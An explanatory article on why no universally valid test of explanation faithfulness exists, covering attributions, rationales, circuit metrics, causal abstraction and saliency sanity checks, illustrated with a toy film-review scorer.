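# Why no universally valid necessary and sufficient test of explanation faithfulness has been found

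## What is a faithful explanation, and what would a universal test of it have to do?

An explanation of an AI model's output is an account of why the model gave that output. People need explanations because neural networks, the kind of model behind today's language systems, compute their outputs from learned numbers called weights, often billions of them, and nobody can see why a model gave a particular output just by looking at its weights. Researchers have developed many methods for producing explanations and many tests of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its output. No known test correctly distinguishes faithful explanations from unfaithful ones for every model and every task.

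A very small model helps make the terms exact because we can see everything it does. Suppose a program scores film reviews from 0 to 1. It gives 0.6 if the review contains "great", "wonderful" or both, and adds 0.4 if it contains "moving". The review "A great film with a wonderful cast and a moving end" contains all three words, so it scores 1.0.

### Forms of explanation

An attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance. There are many ways to compute these numbers, and *MinShap* (2026) counts the Shapley value among the most widely used. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide a group's winnings among the players. For a review, the players are the words and the winnings are the score. To compute the values, we start with an empty review, add the words one at a time, and note how much each word raises the score when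 it is added. We repeat this for every possible order of the words, and a word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders. We average because any single order would be arbitrary, and *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) notes that a player's contribution depends on which players have already joined.

With three words that matter there are six orders to go through:

| Order of arrival | "great" adds | "wonderful" adds | "moving" adds |
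|---|---|---|---|
| great, wonderful, moving | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| great, moving, wonderful | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| moving, great, wonderful | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| wonderful, great, moving | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| wonderful, moving, great | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| moving, wonderful, great | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **0.3** | **0.4** |

The values add up to 1.0, the score of the whole review, as Shapley values always do when the empty review scores zero. The remaining words ("film", "cast" and so on) never add anything to the score, so their values are zero, and leaving them out of the table doesn't affect the other values. The calculation becomes unmanageable for longer inputs because the number of word combinations doubles with each extra word and passes a million at twenty words.

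The program never uses the number 0.3; it gives 0.6 once if either word is present. The two values of 0.3 come from Shapley's convention of splitting credit evenly between interchangeable contributors. That convention is sensible, but it is part of the explanation method rather than the program.

A rationale is a simpler form of explanation that picks out a subset of the input as the part that mattered, without scoring its parts. For the film review, one rationale would be "great" and "moving", and another would be "wonderful" and "moving". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that people commonly make a rationale by keeping the few highest-scoring words of an attribution.

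Explanations can also be written in ordinary sentences. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text explanations, which may include information that is not in the input, from chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. The little scoring program writes no reasoning, but a language model with the same task might first write that the reviewer liked both the cast and the ending, and then give its rating.

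An answer can depend on an explanation only if the explanation comes first, as in a chain of thought. Most attributions and many free-text explanations are post-hoc, meaning they come after the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) uses this difference to distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has "explanatory" faithfulness if it reflects the model's decision-making, a standard that applies to any explanation, post-hoc or not. "Causal" faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, so it applies only when the reasoning comes first.

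### Faithful and plausible

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language processing, uses two extreme cases to show the difference. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation because it leaves nothing out, but it would convince nobody because nobody could follow it. If people were instead asked which features they would use to make the prediction themselves, and their answer were presented as the explanation of the model, it would seem exactly right to them even though it has nothing to do with how the model works.

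The problem with the first extreme, copying the whole model, depends largely on the model's size. A complete copy of the film program takes two lines that anyone can read, so it is both faithful and easy to accept. The second extreme is just as bad for a small model as for a large one. A human reader might reasonably say that the review sounds warm because it praises the cast, but that doesn't explain the program's output, because the program never checks for the word "cast".

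An explanation's oddness is therefore only weak evidence that it is unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues point out that if an explanation of a sentiment model puts most of the weight on "the" and "a", the explanation may be wrong, or the model may really be relying on those words because of some quirk in its training data. Usefulness is no more reliable as a sign of faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every highlight would be a false account of what the model did.

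US consumer-finance rules require a lender that refuses credit to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, *Comment for 1002.9*, official interpretation). If the lender takes those reasons from a plausible but unfaithful explanation of an opaque model, the applicant receives a false account of the refusal and may spend a year fixing something that never counted against her.

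The definition of faithfulness has hardly changed since 2020. Jacovi and Goldberg's wording from that year is nearly interchangeable with that of Shanklin and colleagues from 2026, except that Shanklin and colleagues refer to the model's "behavior" where Jacovi and Goldberg refer to its reasoning process. But the definition is loose. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves ask what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare two of them. They find that researchers mostly devise a test and use it in place of a definition. Lyu and colleagues found the same habit four years later.

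### What a universal test would have to do

A faithfulness test, or metric, is a procedure that gives an explanation a pass, a fail or a score. A black-box test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box test also uses its internal computation. Both classify explanations as faithful or unfaithful, and both can err by passing an unfaithful explanation (a false pass) or failing a faithful one (a false fail). *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) treats programs that detect unfaithful chains of thought this way, as predictors that make errors and whose scores become verdicts once someone chooses a threshold.

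A necessary test is one that every faithful explanation passes, so any explanation that fails it is unfaithful. A sufficient test is one that only faithful explanations pass, so passing it proves that an explanation is faithful.

Either property is easy to achieve on its own. A test that passes every explanation is necessary, and one that fails every explanation is sufficient, but neither is useful. More realistic tests can have a milder form of the same problem. For attributions meant to divide the film review's score among its words, a reasonable requirement is completeness, which means that the numbers add up to the score. The Shapley values meet it, at 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0, but so does an attribution that gives 1.0 to "cast" and zero to every other word. Completeness is therefore necessary for attributions of this kind but far from sufficient.

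A test that passes an explanation only if it repeats the program's rule word for word has the opposite fault. It passes no false explanations, but it also rejects an accurate French translation of the rule and the Shapley values.

A necessary and sufficient test passes every faithful explanation and no others. For the film program, a careful person could come close to this by comparing each explanation with the rule. The rule would serve as ground truth, an independently known correct answer for checking a verdict. A universally valid test would have to be necessary and sufficient for every model and every task, including models whose reasoning nobody has written down as a rule.

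Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be measured by degree rather than given a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation is an approximation, they argue, so it loses information and will differ from the model's actual reasoning on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might do well enough on film reviews but badly on question answering.

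This is a good argument against demanding perfect explanations, but it does less to make a universal test easier to find. A universal graded test would always have to rank the more faithful explanation higher, and that is no easier to check than a pass or a fail. Graded scores also still need a threshold when someone has to act on them. A lender has to decide whether to send the letter, and a stricter cut-off that rejects more bad explanations will generally reject more good ones too.

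The word "sufficient" causes confusion here because DeYoung and colleagues introduced a widely used measure for rationales called sufficiency. It is the drop in the model's score when only the rationale is kept and the rest of the input is deleted, and lower is better. If only "great" and "moving" are kept from the film review, the program still gives 1.0, so the drop is zero, a perfect result. The name means that the words are enough for the model to give its output, not that the measure is enough to prove faithfulness. The whole review, offered as its own rationale, also has a sufficiency score of zero, even though it doesn't single out any words.

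### Where the claim comes from

Manna and Sett (2024) write that they know of no "universally valid necessary and sufficient approach" to evaluating faithfulness. They make this statement after criticizing existing metrics in *A Tale of Two Imperatives*, a study of whether explanation methods still work on chest X-ray models trained to protect patients' privacy. They cite the survey by Lyu and colleagues, where the claim is worded differently.

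Earlier that year, Manna and Sett (2024) had similarly written in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* that there is currently no necessary and sufficient condition for faithfulness, again citing the survey. They also propose a test, which is to find a small change to a text that flips the model's answer and then check whether the explanation changes too, on the grounds that a different answer must have come from different reasoning. They present this test as necessary but not sufficient. They think it is more practical to run several necessary tests than to wait for a complete set of conditions.

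Lyu and colleagues say, more modestly, that there is "still no universally accepted standard for evaluating faithfulness", and that many existing tests check only a necessary condition. They add that an explanation method can pass every test based on axioms, such as completeness, and still be unfaithful, although each pass is some reason for more confidence. They recommend using more than one kind of test.

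A field can accept an invalid test or overlook a valid one, so Manna and Sett's stronger claim, about validity, is their own reading of the survey. It is a fair reading, since a survey this broad would probably have included a test that anyone had shown to be right in every case. But it only establishes that two well-read researchers had not come across such a test by the end of 2024, which leaves open whether one is impossible or merely undiscovered.

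No later work has overturned it. In July 2026, Sun still called faithfulness an open validation problem, arguing that every test relies on a proxy with its own assumptions. A few months later, Shanklin and colleagues examined three established measures, including the sufficiency score, and showed that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

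## Why can a model's reasoning not simply be looked up?

We can check an explanation of the film program because we have the program's rule. Nobody has such a rule for an ordinary neural network, and researchers usually give this as the reason faithfulness tests are hard to validate. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) write that ground truth is lacking because it would require knowing the model's internal reasoning.

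We can check a test's verdict only if we know whether the explanation was faithful. To know that, we need a description of the model's actual reasoning in the terms that the explanation uses. Without one, we can't tell whether a test is right or which of two tests makes fewer mistakes.

A model's reasoning can sometimes be looked up, because researchers can build models whose reasoning they know in advance. For other models, the three obvious places to look are people's judgment of the explanation, the model's outputs, and the numbers inside the model.

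### Human judgment

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation of a model is accurate, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. Nobody can calibrate a test on explanations labeled "faithful" and "unfaithful" either, because the people writing the labels would already have to understand the model.

An explanation method can be useful even to people who already understand a model. An engineer who has spent a year working out how one model behaves might still want an automatic method that explains it to customers. People who don't understand the model have trouble checking such explanations. They can check a completed sudoku that they could never have solved, because the rules define a solution, but they have no comparable rules for an explanation of a neural network. They can judge only whether it seems sensible,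 which is plausibility.

An odd-looking explanation may be accurate, and a misleading one is harder to notice when it looks sensible. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of an image model that recognizes a bird, with a heat map showing the regions that supposedly mattered. A map that highlights the bird looks right and would reassure a viewer, but a flawed model and a flawed explanation could together produce it.

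The correct answers to the task don't reveal the model's reasoning either. If a film review is labeled positive, we still don't know how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg add that we should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and that a test based on correct answers favors explanations of what the model should have done.

### Outputs

Anyone with access to a model can collect as many outputs as they like, but different procedures can produce exactly the same outputs. Lyu and colleagues give sorting algorithms as a simple example. Selection sort finds the smallest number in a list, swaps it into first place, and repeats this with the rest. Insertion sort works from left to right, moving each number back until it is in the right place among those already handled.

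Given the list 2, 3, 1, selection sort first swaps the 2 and the 1, which gives 1, 3, 2. Insertion sort leaves the 3 in place and then moves the 1 to the front. Both programs produce 1, 2, 3, and their outputs match on every other list too. The explanation "It began by finding the smallest number" is true of selection sort and false of insertion sort, but no one can tell from the sorted lists alone which program produced them. Timing the programs might distinguish them, since insertion sort is much faster on a list that is already in order, but running time isn't part of the output.

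Two versions of the film program could differ in the same way. One might look for "great" and then look for "wonderful" only if "great" is missing, while the other might look for "wonderful" first. Both would give our review 1.0 and agree on every other review. Our review contains both words, so the first version never looks for "wonderful" and the second never looks for "great". The rationale "great" and "moving" therefore describes what the first version did, but not what the second did. A black-box test uses only the scores, so it must give this rationale the same verdict for both versions and will be wrong about one of them.

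Outputs can still settle some questions about the program's behavior. The Shapley values in the previous section depend only on the scores of shortened reviews, so they are the same for both versions and anyone can recompute them to check. But the value of 0.3 for "wonderful" does not show that the program found and used that word.

### Weights

We can learn how a sorting program works by reading its code. With a neural network whose weights are public, we can record every multiplication that led to an answer, so in one sense the reasoning isn't hidden. But the record consists of numbers, while an explanation consists of statements such as "the score was high because the ending moved the reviewer". To check that statement against the record, we need a rule for deciding which patterns of numbers would make it true, and a copy of the weights doesn't include one.

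A suitable statement of a model's reasoning may not always exist. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that nobody knows which models or decisions can be described in human-readable concepts.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, raise a related difficulty about language models that explain their own answers. A model might use entirely different parameters to produce an answer and an explanation that agree, or it might use the same parameters for both and contradict itself. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that we would have to inspect the model's internals to find out, but that it would still be unclear how far the two sets of parameters could differ before we should call the explanation unfaithful. For example, we could not tell from a measured overlap of 60 percent whether the explanation was faithful.

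### Could research on models' mechanisms supply the answer?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are already trying to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can understand, and to locate each step of the algorithm in the network. Unlike neuroscientists, they can record the activity of every neuron, overwrite any of it, and run the model again. If they recovered the algorithm, we could check explanations against it.

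For that to work, someone has to establish that the recovered algorithm is the right one. A much-studied example concerns sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the language model GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified by hand a circuit, meaning a part of the network's components and connections, that they believed was responsible. They tested it by leaving the circuit alone and overwriting the activity of the other components, a procedure called ablation. Then they calculated how much of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one remained:

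score = (preference with only the circuit intact ÷ preference of the full model) × 100

The circuit scored 87%, where 100% would mean that it did as well as the whole model.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes that all seemed reasonable. The score rose substantially when they overwrote individual connections instead of whole components. In the version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median was well over 100%. The score fell when they overwrote activity at every word position instead of only at selected ones. Averaging the percentages for separate sentences gave a much higher result than calculating one percentage from the averages. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same procedure.

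Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, Miller and colleagues think a circuit defined by its connections should be tested by overwriting connections. But the procedures often test different things. Setting a component's activity to zero removes everything it contributes, possibly including the information that a name should come next. Replacing the activity with an average over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, so the test concerns only the choice between names.

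The same ambiguity appeared in a tiny model that a compiler had built from a known program. One connection in it carried only the positions of the characters in the input, which are the same for every input. Overwriting that connection with activity from another input changes nothing, so under this test the connection is not part of the circuit. Overwriting it with zeros destroys the position information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit when zeros are used. There were therefore two candidates for the "ground truth" circuit, even though the program was known.

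Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a sharper contrast in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital-city questions barely changed that preference, because the values were nearly constant across questions. Whether these neurons matter to the answer "Paris" therefore depends on whether we compare their activity with zero or with their activity on another question.

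### Many explanations for one network

Researchers could agree on a single procedure, as they do on units of measurement. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether fixed criteria would then pick out a single explanation. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. As with sorting, XOR can be computed in several ways. A network might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it might check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

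The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 different circuits reproduced the function perfectly by themselves. The researchers found an average of about 536 ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates, or more than 45,000 interpretations in total.

For example, suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 0.9 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", but AND if we put the cut-off at 0.7. The activity is the same in both cases, and we can't tell from the neuron which cut-off to use.

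Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied the neurons' activity from a run on one input into a run on another, and made the corresponding swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Both algorithms achieved perfect accuracy, through a combined total of 159 different mappings onto the network.

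The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

Some of this multiplicity is harmless. If two separate parts of a network each compute XOR, a complete account can mention both. Multiple interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss because they disagree about what the same activity means. These findings also come from toy networks. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer explanations, so a large model trained on many tasks might be less ambiguous, although the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four functions. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models must show why. It is reasonable to require this before using such interpretations as a standard for checking explanations,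 but the requirement isn't evidence that the problem persists.

Yavuz provides some evidence that it does, from three pretrained language models with one to two billion parameters. The questions had two steps. For example, one about *The Lion King* had Simba as the intermediate answer and Scar as the final one. Overwriting twelve selected neurons with their activity from the first-step question made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. This was more common when the model's initial confidence was low. Many of these cases may be the harmless kind, in which several neurons share a function, but they still undermine any claim that one particular set of neurons is *the*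 reason for an answer.

### How much freedom should the mapping have?

In these experiments, the researchers kept the mapping from activity to concepts fairly simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They studied causal abstraction, a theory of when a network implements an algorithm. Roughly, it must be possible to map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. The definition doesn't limit how complicated the mapping can be.

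Sutter and colleagues proved that if any mapping is allowed, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves it. The proof has four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

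If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a powerful enough mapping can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and write back activity that produces the required output. The mapping then does the reasoning that we meant to attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using the task of completing sentences with the right name and several of the smaller Pythia language models (31 million to 410 million parameters). With a flexible mapping, an account of how a model works out the right name reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. That account is false, because those models had learned nothing.

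There are two sensible ways to restrict the mapping. One is to require that it work on new material, since accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names missing from the mapping's training data. The other is to allow only linear mappings, which came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favor linear mappings here but say they can't formally justify the preference, and other researchers have found concepts that networks seem to encode nonlinearly. The theorem therefore shows that a perfect score is meaningful only once someone has decided which mappings to allow, not that all mappings are equally good.

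### What is missing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a constructive response. It takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. In its framework, an explanation is a simplified model for answering questions about a network, such as what the output would be if a certain neuron were set to zero. Researchers must choose which questions count and how often each is asked, what forms of explanation to allow, and how to measure errors. The best explanation *e* is then the one with the lowest average error:

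L(*e*) = average over questions *q* of D(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

Here D is the chosen measure of error. Once researchers have made these choices, which explanation is best is a matter of fact, although several may tie. Researchers can make progress by adding questions, which can break ties between explanations that had no errors on the earlier questions.

A network may run one particular algorithm whatever questions we ask about it, as a realist might argue. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* allows for this, but the realist still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always identify it. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that were both accurate and minimal, and two equally simple explanations can be mirror images of each other.

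*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation and calls for further theory to complement it. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as the assumption that overwriting a model's internal activity doesn't activate a circuit that played no part in the original answer.

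Another response is to stop looking for a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that rival explanations may be acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network, and that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. On this view, a pragmatist could accept all 45,000 interpretations of the XOR network, though a realist would say that most of them are false. Prediction and control may be enough for an engineer, but a faithfulness test has to establish whether an account of the network is accurate.

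More data about the network wouldn't settle that disagreement, because both sides already know every weight and can calculate the effect of any change. They lack an agreed rule for deciding when a given computation makes a given sentence about it true. The programming language provides such a rule for the film program, because it defines what the machine must do to check whether a review contains "great", but there is no agreed equivalent for the weights of a neural network.

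## Are the conditions that tests check really necessary for faithfulness?

Necessary tests are attractive because a single failure disproves faithfulness, even when nobody knows how the model reasons. Researchers have proposed many conditions for such tests to check, and often call them axioms or sanity checks. But most of the tests also need an assumption about how models work:

if the explanation is faithful *and* the assumption is true, the explanation passes.

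When an explanation fails a test, either the explanation is unfaithful or the assumption behind the test is false. The failure disproves faithfulness only if we can rule out a false assumption.

### Three assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests that researchers were using in 2020. They set them out without endorsing them.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Researchers use it to reject a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same outputs. They also use it to reject an explanation that leads to different predictions from the model's, such as a list of rules that classifies a review as negative when the model classifies it as positive. The second use is safer because it assumes only that models that reason in the same way make the same predictions.

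The *prediction assumption* is that, on similar inputs, a single model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers use it to argue against methods whose explanations change a lot when the input and output barely change.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Researchers use it to disprove attributions by deleting the words with the highest scores and checking whether the output changes. The film program violates this assumption. Deleting either "great" or "wonderful" alone leaves the output at 1.0 because the other word is still there, but deleting both lowers it to 0.4.

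### Same outputs, same explanation?

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed implementation invariance, the condition that two networks with equal outputs for every input must also have identical attributions. They reasoned that an attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and that the steps in between are irrelevant to this division. Training can also produce different weights that compute the same function, and they didn't want attributions to depend on which weights it produced.

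They used this condition to reject DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass the output score back through the network one layer at a time. The rules for passing it back can give different results when the same calculation is arranged differently.

Lyu and colleagues don't accept implementation invariance as a necessary condition, because programs such as sorting algorithms can produce the same outputs in different ways. If one version of the film program finds "great" and the other finds "wonderful", a method that correctly reports the word each version found violates the condition.

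Shapley values, by contrast, are the same for both versions, so a method that gives different values must have miscalculated them for at least one version. Implementation invariance is therefore necessary for explaining how outputs depend on inputs, as Sundararajan and colleagues were trying to do, but not for explaining the process that produced the outputs.

### Sensitivity to the input

Sundararajan and colleagues also required attributions to be sensitive to the input. They compared each input with a baseline that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. A feature that never affects the output must get a score of zero.

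One simple kind of attribution, the gradient, fails the first requirement. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes as we change a feature slightly. Consider this function of a single number:

f(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

The function's output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output has risen from 0 to 1 and only *x* can be responsible, but the gradient at 2 is zero.

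The failure shows that the gradient doesn't explain the difference from the baseline, so anyone who presents it as that explanation is wrong. But a gradient of zero still correctly describes how the model responds to a slight change in *x*.

The second requirement has a similar limit. If the film program added 0.1 for "cast" and immediately subtracted it, the word should get no credit for the score, but a full account of the process would have to mention it.

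Even attributions that meet both requirements can disagree. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0), and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It gives all the credit to the first number, which is smaller at every point on the line. The Shapley values give each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

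*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) added further axioms to single out integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it proves uniqueness from four other sets of axioms. Each proof supports the method only for someone who already accepts every axiom in the set, and a longer set gives critics more axioms to reject.

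### Shifting every pixel

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether explanations stay the same when a change to the input makes no difference to the model. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network that compensates exactly for this shift. If a neuron in the first layer computes *w·x* + *b* and the shift is *m*, the second network uses the bias *b* − *w·m* instead of *b*:

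*w·*(*x* + *m*) + *b* − *w·m* = *w·x* + *b*

Every later calculation is therefore identical, so the internal activity matches as well as the outputs. This is a much better reason to expect matching explanations than matching outputs alone.

Gradients passed the test, but multiplying the gradient by the input, another common method, failed. A black pixel has the value 0 in the first network, so this method always gives it a score of zero, but the pixel has the value −1 in the second network and usually gets a nonzero score. Kindermans and colleagues could choose a shift that made a drawing of a cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

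Integrated gradients passed the test with a black image as the baseline and failed with an image of zeros. But an image of zeros is black for the first network and white for the second. The first explanation therefore shows why the output differs from the output for a black image, and the second shows why it differs from the output for a white one, so both could be correct.

The black baseline also failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern instead of a constant. This again changed the comparison, because the pattern shifted the digits but not the baseline. If we shift the baseline *x*₀ by the same pattern *m*, the difference (*x* + *m*) − (*x*₀ + *m*) is still *x* − *x*₀, and the explanations match again. The condition is sound as long as the baseline shifts with the data. When it doesn't, a failure is a good reason to state the baseline alongside the explanation, since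 a reader who assumes the wrong baseline will misunderstand the scores.

### Randomizing the model

An edge detector can turn a photograph of a bird into a convincing heat map without using a model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests to catch explanation methods that behave like this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and checked whether the heat maps changed. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network to memorize them, and compared its heat maps with those of a normally trained network.

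Gradients changed in both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer. Guided BackProp, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed however many layers were randomized. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible and the sizes of the scores stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed scores and the original ones fell to zero almost immediately.

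Lyu and colleagues consider this a more sensible condition than implementation invariance. An explanation method that ignores the weights can't show what the model learned. Later researchers questioned whether methods that fail the test ignore the weights.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so an accurate heat map could highlight it for both a trained and an untrained network. They therefore built tasks in which the heat maps for the two networks should differ. In one, each image combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided BackProp, which had failed the original test, passed this one. It highlighted both pictures for an untrained network but, correctly, only the espresso for the trained one.

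Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argued that a faithful explanation should often stay partly the same. They divide the network into lower layers φ, which keep their weights, and upper layers *g*, which get random ones:

f(*x*) = *g*(φ(*x*))

If a patch of grass has no effect on the output of a network's lower layers, it has no effect on the network's output, whatever the upper layers do. The grass should therefore score zero both before and after the upper layers are randomized. Many image networks also have skip connections, which carry information around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, the network's outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a large change in the explanation would have been a mistake.

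Random noise, on the other hand, gets an excellent score, because the usual measure of similarity between two heat maps depends on how their pixels vary together, and the pixels of two unrelated noise maps don't. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomization affects a method's explanations at all, not to rank methods that pass.

Not everyone has followed this advice. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomization for a new image model and takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", although noise would also have produced low similarity.

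### Agreement in sign

A positive score in an attribution usually means that a feature raised the model's confidence in its answer, and a negative score means that it lowered it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check this for the feature with the largest score, positive or negative. They remove the feature and calculate

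ΔC = confidence with the feature − confidence without it.

If the score and ΔC have opposite signs, the explanation fails.

They applied the test to nine explanation methods. Some of the worst results came from attention weights, which many language models use to set how much they draw on each word. These failed for 31% of the Yelp reviews, 28% of the news articles and 40% of the questions about images. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't mark a word that counted against the answer. Multiplying them by their gradients, which can be negative, cut the failures to between 2% and 6%.

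Lyu and colleagues accept the condition but caution that removing a word can leave nonsense, which may be enough to lower the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues tried to limit this problem by averaging over three ways of removing a feature.

A correct attribution can also fail when removal causes no such trouble. Suppose we change the film program so that a review scores 0.6 if it contains either "great" or "wonderful", but 0.5 if it contains both. In "A great film with a wonderful cast", each of the two words adds 0.6 if it comes first and subtracts 0.1 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. But deleting "great" raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6, so the test counts its positive value as an error, even though it is the correct Shapley value.

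A Shapley value averages a word's effect over many combinations of words, whereas the test measures the effect of one deletion from the full text. The two must agree if the words contribute independently, as the linearity assumption requires. Otherwise, agreement in sign is necessary only for scores meant to give the effect of that one deletion.

### Stability under small changes

The earliest robustness test required similar inputs to have similar explanations. Researchers later limited this requirement to inputs that also produce similar outputs, since a tiny change in the input can change a model's answer. The remaining assumption is that when a model gives similar answers to similar inputs, it must have reached them in similar ways.

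Lyu and colleagues give a counterexample with two pictures of a cat that differ only in the length of its fur. A model might recognize the first cat by its body and the second by its ears, with equal confidence. In the film program, swapping in a synonym is enough to change the faithful rationale. The program gives "A great film" and "A wonderful film" the same score, but it finds a different word in each.

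Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, looked for this behavior in trained models. To see when the reasoning had changed without relying on an explanation method, they built a two-part model. The first part selects some of the words, and the second classifies the text from those words alone. If the selected words are completely different, the second part has used different evidence.

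They then replaced a few words in film reviews with synonyms, searching for replacements that kept the answer the same but changed the selection as much as possible. With 10% of the words replaced, the new selection had no words in common with the original selection for 31.8% of the reviews, and with 20% replaced, for 50.5%. They counted a word and its synonym as the same word, so the replacements don't explain the difference.

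Ju and colleagues searched for these worst cases in a model built to make its selection visible, and the rates may be much lower for ordinary edits to ordinary models. But attacks on explanation methods are also designed to find worst cases. In one attack that Ju and colleagues discuss, changing fewer than 10% of the words on average reduced the rank correlation between the old and new attributions by over 20%. The attackers concluded that the explanation methods were fragile, but the models' reasoning may have changed instead.

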